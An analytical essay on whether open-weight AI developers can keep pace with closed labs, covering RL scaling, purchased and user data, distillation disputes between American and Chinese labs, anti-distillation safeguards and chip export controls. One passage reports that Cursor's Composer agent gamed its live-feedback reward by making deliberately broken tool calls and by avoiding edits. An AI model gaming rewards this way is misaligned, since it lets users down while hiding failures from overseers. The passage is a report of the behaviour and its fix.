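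Prime Intellect runs an open collection of RL environments, the Environments Hub, and pays outsiders to add to it. Besides training models with RL, developers can use an open environment to test models or generate training examples, as Prime Intellect's staff explain in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. But the company's *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* (2025) contrasts the success of RL-trained open-weight models with the state of the open tools and environments for training them. Open collections probably help newcomers and academics more than they help Moonshot, which needs difficult tasks that few outsiders can write.

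The lag formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of private environments. If they doubled the time that methods take to spread, from three months to six, the lag would grow by only about 1.3 months, assuming compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Private environments could produce a much wider gap only if followers could not obtain them at all.

### What a ceiling would mean for followers

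Followers would benefit if RL stopped paying off beyond a certain point. Khatri and colleagues found such a point for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. They described the share of unseen problems that the model solves as a function of RL compute, C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The paper's largest experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The fitted values were 0.645 for A and 1.7 for B, so more training of this kind would not have taken the model much beyond 64.5 percent.

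With those values, a tenfold advantage in RL compute soon stops mattering. The table compares two labs that train the same model on the same problems.

| Follower's compute | Follower's share of the possible gain | Share with ten times the compute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × C_mid | 50% | 98% | 48 points |
| 2 × C_mid | 76% | 99% | 23 points |
| 5 × C_mid | 94% | almost 100% | 6 points |
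| 10 × C_mid | 98% | almost 100% | 2 points |

In practice, the leader would move to a higher curve. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by using a larger base model, longer attempts and larger batches of tasks, all of which cost money. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, overtook the small model's best result with a sixth of the small model's RL compute. A lab that can afford the larger base model can therefore spend less on RL and still get better results. The follower may reach the old ceiling some months later, when the leader has already moved to a new one. The follower would then lag behind, but the lag would not necessarily grow.

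A lab with little compute can also choose the wrong training recipe, because some that look best in short runs level off sooner. Khatri and colleagues reduced this risk by publishing their recipe and a way to forecast a long run's results from its first half. But their work covers only mathematics and some programming, and leaves agent tasks for future research.

The ceiling may not be general. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that RL gains can approximately follow either an S-shaped curve or a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. If the line is straight, a lab with ten times the compute of another stays the same number of points ahead as both labs scale up. How well either curve predicted later training varied with the training problems and the test.

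Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that RL is approaching its limits and that most further gains will come from letting models work longer on each question. That would shift costs from training to use, and the cost of use recurs with every customer. Epoch AI replied that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls quickly. If Epoch AI is right, whoever offers a new capability first would pay the most for it, and that is usually a closed lab.

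### How DeepSeek copied o1

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known example of a follower catching up in RL. It matched much of o1's performance within months, although OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1. DeepSeek described its own method in detail. The method included a simple form of RL that compares a model's attempts with one another, so it doesn't need a second model to estimate how well each attempt is going. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model learned mainly from problems whose answers a program could check.

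R1's tenfold saving in training compute is weak evidence of how much compute RL needs. Epoch AI's estimates, 4×10^24 operations for R1 and a speculative 4×10^25 for o1, cover all of each model's training. For o1, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added relatively little compute afterwards, so most of the tenfold difference comes from pretraining. R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours are a better guide to RL compute, and a thousand chips could do that much work in just over four days.

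R1 shows that a follower can quickly reproduce a new training method while the method is still cheap. Rich labs can do it even faster. Anson Ho, also writing for Epoch AI, passed on a rumor that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Mathematics was also an unusually easy starting point, because the model needs no simulated software and the grader only has to check an answer. Agent tasks need a working software environment and much longer attempts.

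### Kimi K3.1 Pro and agent tasks

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test of whether followers can keep up with expensive RL. According to Moonshot's Kimi blog, the company turned K3 into K3.1 Pro with additional RL on hundreds of kinds of task at once. It also rebuilt the systems that run the model's attempts at tasks and set up a shared platform to check the quality of environments. Moonshot says each addition of RL compute now brings stable, predictable returns.

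The results support at least part of that claim. Moonshot went from 13 to 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in just over three months without pretraining a new model. This is strong evidence that an open-weight developer can run large-scale RL on agent tasks.

Moonshot AI's improvement is weaker evidence that followers can do so cheaply, because the company has disclosed neither the compute nor the training data behind it. Many of the other gains it reported were on its own tests. Other open-weight developers may not be able to repeat the improvement. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples of good work, because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Inkling did not reach the frontier despite its 30 million attempts, though Lambert called its scores decent.

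### Tasks unlike the training environments

RL improves the skills it trains much more reliably than other skills. Cheng and colleagues trained two open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made the Qwen model better at programming, but not at every other task.

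Part of the reason is that RL makes a model favor the strategies that worked in training. The Qwen model's sampled answers to a question used an average of 3.24 different approaches before RL and 2.66 after. If a new task needs an approach that training has suppressed, the model does worse. But RL can also help with rare skills. The Qwen model's success rate on a planning puzzle called BoxNet rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, although it had trained only on mathematics. These were small models and short runs, so the effects may differ in size for frontier models trained on hundreds of kinds of task.

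Before releasing K3.1 Pro, a frontier-scale model, Moonshot removed security-related material from the later stages of training but kept general programming tasks. The released model still solved 81 percent of the tasks in an internal test of writing working exploits, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material. Most of the ability therefore did not depend on the removed material, though programming is closely related to hacking and the base model was probably trained on text about both.

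Training seems to help less on tasks that differ more from the ones trained on. K3.1 Pro improved far less on expert-level questions and research physics than on coding. Lambert thinks closed models are most valuable for unusual requests. Brand, who used K3 at work, found its code simpler and easier to read than code from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but Codex caught unusual cases that K3 had missed. Open-weight models also take longer to catch up on private benchmarks than on public ones.

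This evidence suggests that open-weight models do worse on tasks unlike the ones they trained on, but it doesn't prove that a shortage of environments is the cause. Closed labs may have larger base models that retain more information about obscure subjects, and open-weight developers may tune their models more heavily to public tests. Closed models also do worse on tasks that are new to them, but fewer tasks will be new to a model whose lab has paid for more kinds of training environments.

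The timing is consistent with the view that RL favors the richest labs. Catch-up times on public and private benchmarks have lengthened since January 2025, when RL was still cheap. But on Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than R1 had been, even though the leading labs had by then spent heavily on RL for almost two years.

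## Do private data and user feedback give a lasting lead?

When people use a closed lab's agent at work, the lab learns which jobs they need done and where the agent fails. Training on this information could improve the lab's models on everyday work that its rivals never see. That could be one reason open-weight models do worse on unfamiliar tasks. But only some kinds of private data require having customers, and anyone with enough money can buy the rest.

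| Asset | How it improves a model | How fast it ages | Can a rival get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased text, including private code | adds knowledge missing from the public internet | slowly | often, from another seller |
| Expert-written tasks | give the model difficult work to practise | once the model solves them reliably | yes, by buying them later or building its own |
| Logs of users at work | show what people ask for and how they correct an agent | over months, as people hand over bigger jobs | partly, through its own product or synthetic data |
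| Live feedback | rewards or penalizes what the current model does | within hours, once the model changes | only with enough users of its own |

### Text and tasks that money can buy

Kourabi and Patel believe companies have bought defunct startups just to get their private code. One codebase can supply many training tasks. A method called SWE-smith, for example, has a language model plant errors in working code or undo real changes, and keeps a task only if the new bug makes an existing test fail. The method also works on public code, so a rival without private code can still make the same kind of task.

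The leading American labs spend heavily on such data. OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT Agent. At the usual price of about $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost about $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that OpenAI spent more on data than Anthropic and was building its own data team to avoid paying suppliers' profit margins. They put the annual revenue of Surge, one of those suppliers, at close to $1 billion.

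By July, Interconnects wrote of Anthropic's "billion dollar budgets" for data. A billion dollars a year would be about four fifths of MiniMax and Z.ai's combined spending on all research and development, at their rate in the first half of 2026.

Chinese labs rely more on their own staff. Lambert reported in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that the labs found domestic suppliers' work relatively poor and often preferred to build environments themselves. Their researchers spend a lot of time building them, and ByteDance and Alibaba have in-house labelling teams. But Chinese venture capital firms have been trying to set up suppliers that would undercut Western prices, according to Kourabi and Patel.

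Purchased tasks also become less useful over time. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* notes that existing tasks stop teaching a model anything new as it improves, so many of the new ones had to be hard enough that even frontier models failed them. Followers can still train weaker models on tasks that the leader's model always solves, and by then the seller may offer those tasks at a discount. A library of expert-written tasks therefore probably gives its first buyer a lead of some months, not a permanent one.

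The head start could grow as AI moves into new professions. Programmers have published huge amounts of code on GitHub, but accountants, lawyers and doctors have no equivalent. Lambert expects open models to struggle more in these fields because the data is more private.

### Lambert's argument about distribution

Lambert argued in Interconnects in mid-2026 that RL has made direct access to a model's users more important for improving the model. People who use Claude Code or Codex at work supply realistic tasks all day, and their reactions can serve as rewards. Lambert called this "the first clear technical area" that closed labs could dominate. A better agent would then attract more users, who would supply more training data.

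Lambert expects closed models to do best as assistants to individual knowledge workers, who keep bringing them new problems. He expects open models to do better in repetitive automation, where a company can test a cheap model on one job and then leave it running.

This is a forecast. In February, Lambert had written that research compute, purchased data and user data were all providing only small advantages so far, or "relatively fine margins".

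Some companies seem to put a high value on direct access to users. OpenAI was willing to give up revenue from models sold through the coding tool Cursor, which the market research firm IDC (2026) interpreted as a sign that OpenAI wants to control how its strongest models reach developers. SpaceX, which now owns the developer of the Grok models, bought Cursor in August for $60 billion (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*), about 1.7 times Moonshot's valuation in July. Neither decision shows how much user data alone is worth, because SpaceX also got a product and its staff, and OpenAI may not have wanted to supply a competitor.

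### How Cursor trains on its users

Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of training on live feedback. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

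0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's training pushes its model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is more than 25 percent. The method needs feedback on the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new user responses, which took one and a half to two hours per step.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model improved mainly by making fewer suggestions that users didn't accept.

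Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and turns their responses into rewards.
2. It adjusts the model's weights.
3. It checks that the new version has not become worse, using tests that include CursorBench, a benchmark based on its own engineers' coding sessions.
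4. It releases the new version to users.

In a controlled comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and response time fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are useful but modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles produced them.

Training on live feedback also gives a model new ways to cheat. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer tried to use a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty. It also began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. A rival would need experience fixing such problems as well as the data.

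The basic method of learning from user feedback is easy to copy, but users are harder to simulate. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the Tab system, which counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab within ten seconds. Jackson and colleagues say that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person in charge of it, and that models of users introduce errors.

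It is less clear how many users a follower needs. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as much feedback makes the signal only about three times as precise. A company with a tenth of Cursor's traffic could collect the same amount of feedback in about two days instead of five hours. It would update its model less often but could still use the method. Traffic matters more for rare kinds of work, which a small company may rarely see, and for long tasks. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but an agent that works alone for several hours gets fewer but clearer judgments.

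### Who sees how people use an open-weight model

Open-weight models often reach users through other companies' products. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company built Composer 2 by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on a large amount of code, then using RL in close copies of Cursor sessions, with a mix of tasks that reflected the most common uses. Its score on CursorBench rose from 36.0 to 61.3, close to GPT-5.4's 63.9. Cursor has reported much smaller improvements from live feedback, though on a different measure.

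Knowing what users do can thus bring an open-weight model close to the frontier in one field. But Cursor, not Moonshot, had that knowledge, and soon used it to train a closed competitor, Grok 4.5, with SpaceX's AI division. Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents.

The same thing happens whenever another company hosts an open-weight model. Requests to a model on Fireworks, for example, go to Fireworks, not to the model's developer. If people run a model on their own computers, the developer sees nothing.

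Developers do benefit from publishing weights. Lambert thinks Chinese labs first published them to gain adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. The delivery company Meituan, for instance, can publish a general model, learn from outsiders' bug reports, and keep specialized versions for its own products. But those reports contain far less information than logs of whole working sessions.

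Chinese labs can also learn from their own customers. Kimi K3's subscribers, for example, could give Moonshot both logs and live feedback, as long as it has enough compute to serve them.

### How much user data has helped so far

Even companies with plenty of user data rely on synthetic, or model-generated, data. For Grok 4.6, Cursor added synthetic material on reasoning and technical concepts, and had Grok 4.5 produce examples of good work for the new model to imitate. Other labs can do much the same without Cursor's logs, though their examples may be less realistic.

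User data has not guaranteed a lead, either. In Lambert's July ranking of labs by their best models, Moonshot came third with Kimi K3, ahead of Grok 4.5, which had trillions of tokens from Cursor. Google DeepMind came seventh, although Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use products such as Docs, Sheets and Gmail. Kourabi and Patel thought internal politics was one reason Google had not yet made use of this.

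The two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, have popular coding agents, which fits Lambert's argument. But they also have far more compute than Moonshot, so their lead doesn't show how much user data contributed.

### Does the gap grow on everyday work?

If user data gives closed labs a lasting advantage, the gap should grow on unfamiliar everyday work but stay flat on public benchmarks. CursorBench comes closest to testing this. Its tasks are messier than those in public coding tests. The typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of the public benchmark SWE-bench. The typical instruction is only 390 characters long. In one task, the model gets a brief complaint about an error message and must find the error's cause in the code and the system's logs.

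Cursor updated the benchmark between March and July 2026, which allows a rough comparison:

| | March (version 3.0) | July (version 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | GPT-5.4, 63.9 | Claude Fable 5, 70.5 |
| Best open-weight model | GLM-5, 42.7 | Kimi K3, 60.8 |
| Score gap | 21.2 points | 9.7 points |

The March results support part of the case for a data advantage. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, the best open-weight model trailed by only 4.5 points, according to the developers' own figures, so public scores greatly understated the gap on everyday programming. But the gap on CursorBench had halved by July, whereas a growing data advantage should have widened it.

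The comparison has weaknesses. Cursor added new kinds of problem between the two versions, including planning, code review and advanced tool use. It also sells models that compete with those it tests, and it admits some of its code accidentally ended up in Grok 4.5's training data.

The gap may also have reopened since July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, which compares only closed models, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51.8 percent on version 4.0. LLM Reference lists Fable 5.2 at 60.0 percent in November. An open-weight model would have had to gain about 8 points in the same period to keep the gap from widening.

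Ruby on Rails (2026) published a separate coding test in September that also showed little difference. Fable 5.1 solved 92 percent of its runs and Kimi K3 solved 90 percent. But Rails is a popular web framework with a lot of public code, so this is familiar work for any model.

Tax work is less familiar, and the gap there is much larger. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for tax agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7. But several closed models did no better than Kimi, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 16.1 percent and Grok 4.7 at 12.2.

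Results also vary a lot between professions. Fable 5.1 scored 32.2 percent on the tax benchmark, far above Grok 4.7, but Grok led 19.6 to 6.7 on a legal benchmark in Cursor's announcement. This suggests scores depend more on which professional tasks each lab has trained on than on how much user data it has. Surge also sells training data, so its customers may have an advantage on its tests.

If Anthropic's lead in tax work comes from purchased tasks, other labs should be able to narrow it by buying or building similar ones, but a lead that comes from data from customers' daily work should be much harder to close. Kimi's score rose from 12.2 percent with K3 to 16.7 percent with K3.1 Pro, which is too small a change to show which explanation is right.

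## How much catching up depends on distillation

A lab that lacks a leader's private data can still train on answers from the leader's closed model, a practice called distillation. Those answers reflect some of what the model learned from purchased tasks, user feedback and expensive training runs, and the follower pays only for the tokens. The more followers rely on distillation to catch up, the more leaders can widen the gap by blocking it.

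### What a student learns from its teacher

In the original technical sense of distillation, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger teacher model gives to all the possible next tokens. Suppose the teacher is continuing "The price of bread" and gives 60 percent to "rose", 35 percent to "increased" and almost nothing to "sang". A student that sees these probabilities learns from this one example that the first two words are both good and the third is not. A student trained only on the teacher's text sees just the word the teacher picked, so it needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

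Full access to a teacher model can save a lot of compute. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes three small models trained to match the probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. They used 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with the teacher's 15 trillion, and took 2 to 10 times less compute than comparable models, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A closed lab can do this with its own models. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, programming interfaces don't reveal the information rivals would need, so they have to train on the models' text output.

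How much student models learn from a teacher's text depends on what the text contains. A final answer shows what good work looks like but not how the teacher arrived at it. The teacher's reasoning shows how, which is why closed labs protect it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes this reasoning as the model's internal record for working through a task and warns that it can help others reproduce the model's abilities. As reasoning has become more important, training examples have become much longer. By the lecture's figures, the average example was about 200 tokens in a well-known 2023 dataset and about 8,000 in a 2025 reasoning dataset.

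A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude this way to provide rewards for RL. But the grader has to read every attempt, and at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, grading 30 million attempts of 500,000 tokens each would cost $120 million. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that Chinese labs cannot afford to use the strongest models as graders and would not gain much if they could.

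### The saving in compute

The best-documented case is DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each. Anson Ho compared the results for Epoch AI on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
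| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model scored 86 percent as high as R1 on MATH but only 36 percent as high on AIME. Distillation also cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by an estimated several times on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. Ho therefore distrusts any estimate based on one benchmark.

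*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) shows how misleading such an estimate can be. It reports that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from an updated R1 scored 86 percent on AIME, about the same as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which took nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. That figure appears to leave out the smaller model's pretraining. Alibaba pretrained both Qwen3-235B and the smaller model's Qwen base on about 36 trillion tokens, and Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion parameters for each token, so the ratio is less than three when pretraining is included.

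A few thousand good examples can greatly improve a model at a narrow skill. *PassNet* (2026) collected 3,899 examples of Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing components for compilers that speed up neural networks. Training on them raised an open-weight Qwen model's score from 0.139 to 0.371, close to a frontier model's 0.410.

Ho found two rough pieces of broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model from the nonprofit Ai2, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of how it was trained. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Ho's guess that the saving is several-fold, but less than tenfold, is based on this limited evidence.

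### What the saving is worth in months

The table applies the lag formula to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, under the earlier assumptions and with compute growing fourfold a year. Only m, the saving from imitation, varies.

| Saving from imitation (m) | Lag |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 month |
| 4 | 6 months |
| 3 | 7 months |
| 2 | 9 months |
| 1 (none) | 12 months |

At these growth rates, effective compute doubles every 3.3 months, so each halving of the saving adds 3.3 months to the lag, whatever the compute ratio. If m is 4, losing the whole saving would more than double the lag in this example. The lag would then settle at the higher level, so blocking distillation would widen the gap once but wouldn't make it keep growing.

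Followers are also unlikely to lose the entire saving, because they have substitutes for distillation. If those substitutes preserved half to three quarters of the saving, the lag would grow by one to three months.

### Could followers manage without closed teachers?

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese labs could manage without distillation. Labs mostly use distilled examples to start a model on a new kind of problem, and the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. American labs get their starting examples from human experts, through companies such as Surge. Chinese labs could do the same, but distilling another model is much cheaper and easier. A lab can even do without starting examples, as DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero.

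Lambert broadly agrees, and adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Builders of fully open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and a smaller model sometimes works better. An open-weight model could therefore replace Claude or GPT as a teacher for some purposes, and nobody can cut off access to it.

An experiment with smaller models supports part of this argument. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation from an outside teacher with the form of RL that DeepSeek used for R1. The student wrote its own attempts and the teacher supplied probabilities for every token, which is more help than any closed model's customer gets. On a programming test, RL brought a 4-billion-parameter student to 46 percent. Distillation from a teacher eight times the student's size never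 brought it above 29 percent, despite using over 100 times as much compute. RL generally did better on mathematics too, even on problems that the student almost never solved and the teacher usually did. Distillation did better only when the student made a single attempt at each mathematics problem.

The best teacher was a copy of the student that had already gone through RL. A fresh student could match that copy on mathematics with a fiftieth of the compute that RL had taken. This reduces the compute needed to build a model with many skills. A lab can train one specialist in mathematics and another in programming, then distill both into a single model. Including the specialists' training, this took 42 percent less compute than RL on both subjects at once. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 both combine specialists in this way, so some of the distillation behind the best open-weight models doesn't use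 rivals' models.

The students in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and the results don't rule out a large benefit from outside examples at the start of training. That benefit should be greatest where the follower is weakest. A few thousand good examples may be enough for the follower to succeed occasionally, which RL requires. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, where American labs are far ahead.

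Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a "temporary setback" that would hurt independent labs most and big technology companies least, because the big companies have plenty of their own data. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are all independent, so the open-weight frontier could suffer more than Chinese AI as a whole.

### The accusations and the replies

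Anthropic made the most detailed accusation on February 23, 2026, when it said three Chinese labs had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms.

| Lab | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
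| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so it evidently valued the newest model's answers. Anthropic claimed that Chinese labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but it published no measurement of this and competes with the labs it accused. Just Security also concluded that Chinese efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone, and noted that OpenAI had made similar allegations about DeepSeek to a House committee.

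In Interconnects, Lambert accepted Anthropic's figures but not its conclusion. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve their models meaningfully. By comparison, one stage of Olmo 3's training used 20 billion. He thought DeepSeek had obtained too little to matter, and did not consider distillation "a crucial factor" in the labs' later stages of training. However, the number of tokens is only a rough guide to distillation's effect. Fewer than 4,000 examples transformed one skill in the compiler experiment, and careless use of a teacher model's outputs can make the student model worse.

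Other evidence shows only that copying took place. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. Ho describes an analysis of characteristic words and phrases suggesting that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but is unsure how much weight to give it.

On July 22, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation. He did not present evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into Moonshot's Kimi K3, and researchers disagreed about whether the timing made it possible, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported further criticism of the missing evidence. Fable 5 had come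 out only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, which might have left time for some late fine-tuning but not for a new pretraining run. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models.

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had already denied rumors that K3 was a distilled copy. On July 21, the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported, he credited the company's own architecture, including K3's attention design and new connections between layers. He also credited its optimizer, the procedure that updates a model's weights during training. The optimizer supposedly learns as much from 20 trillion tokens as training normally does from 40 trillion, which would halve the cost. In the lag formula, halving the cost is worth 3.3 months until rivals adopt the same method. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3's release, conceded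 that distillation could not explain its performance.

Both sides could be partly right. The methods Huang listed make pretraining cheaper, while Claude's answers would mostly help with the later stages, when a model learns to reason and use tools. Moonshot denies that K3 is a copy, but it could still have used some of Claude's answers.

The accusations grew in the fall. In September, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, almost seven times its February figure, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. On September 30, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reported 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts. If each request had yielded 5,000 tokens, the total would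 be 80 million tokens, or 2 percent of what DeepSeek used to distill R1. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July, too late to have shaped much of K3.

The NSA, FBI and CISA also issued a warning covering six Chinese companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on September 9 that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

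### How well safeguards work

Closed labs hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary. Anthropic also looks for suspicious patterns of use, checks some customers more strictly, shares information with other labs, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. The US agencies recommended similar measures, including changing a model's responses when a provider suspects distillation.

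All of these have limits, because an answer that helps a customer can usually help a student too. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that students still learned something useful from the summaries that commercial models show. They also tested defenses that alter the teacher's text. When the imitator used more sophisticated methods, students of the best defended models scored roughly 50 percent higher than the usual tests had suggested. The strongest defense also had a running-time overhead of 2.9 times on school mathematics problems, compared with 1.6 times for another defense. These experiments covered only mathematics, but Allouah and colleagues conclude that strong distillation remains difficult to stop. A lab could protect a model completely by not selling access to it, but it would lose the revenue.

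### The tightening of autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defenses against distillation during 2026, and by the fall these were reportedly affecting Chinese labs. The releases that followed are therefore a rough natural test of how much catching up depends on distillation.

Z.ai's experience suggests that the safeguards worked. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date and instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, on November 23. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the missed date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

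That comes from one anonymous source, and "partly" could mean a little or a lot. GLM-5.5 is also four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, and training runs at a new scale often take longer than planned. New US limits on renting chips abroad took effect on November 19 and threatened to delay the release into 2027, so any further delay will be even weaker evidence about distillation.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence against a heavy dependence on distillation. Moonshot announced the model after the crackdown had begun, and it closed most of the gap on the Intelligence Index. The Chinese columnist She Zongming called it the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation.

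It does refute that extreme claim, but it doesn't show that the safeguards had no effect. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which Moonshot had trained before most of the tightening, and the company could still use any outputs it had already collected. Moonshot also greatly increased its RL at the same time, which could have hidden a loss caused by the safeguards. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. The switch may have come too late to affect K3.1 Pro, but it means Moonshot's next model won't be a clean test of the safeguards either.

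K3.1 Pro's gains fit Lambert's account of where a teacher helps most. K3.1 Pro improved greatly as a coding agent, where Moonshot already had a capable model to build on through RL, but hardly at all on the physics benchmark CritPt. But a shortage of good physics tasks would produce the same pattern.

The safeguards' likely effect would be hard to see in any single release. If they had halved a fourfold saving, the lag would eventually grow by about 100 days (3.3 months). On Raschka's measure, the lag fell by 130 days at once when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

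## Export controls and access to chips

Distillation reduces the compute a follower needs, but Chinese labs still need advanced chips, and the US government restricts which ones they can get. These restrictions affect the gap because most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. They depend on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese lab with a closed model faces the same limits as one that publishes its weights, while an American open-weight developer faces very few.

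### From October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules for chips. It has generally tightened them since October 2022, but "in fits and starts" (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS begins to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. |
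| November 2023 | BIS tightens both sets of controls and requires licenses for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever they operate. |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that system. |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. |
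| May 2026 | BIS confirms that the 2023 requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the supply of chips to overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. |

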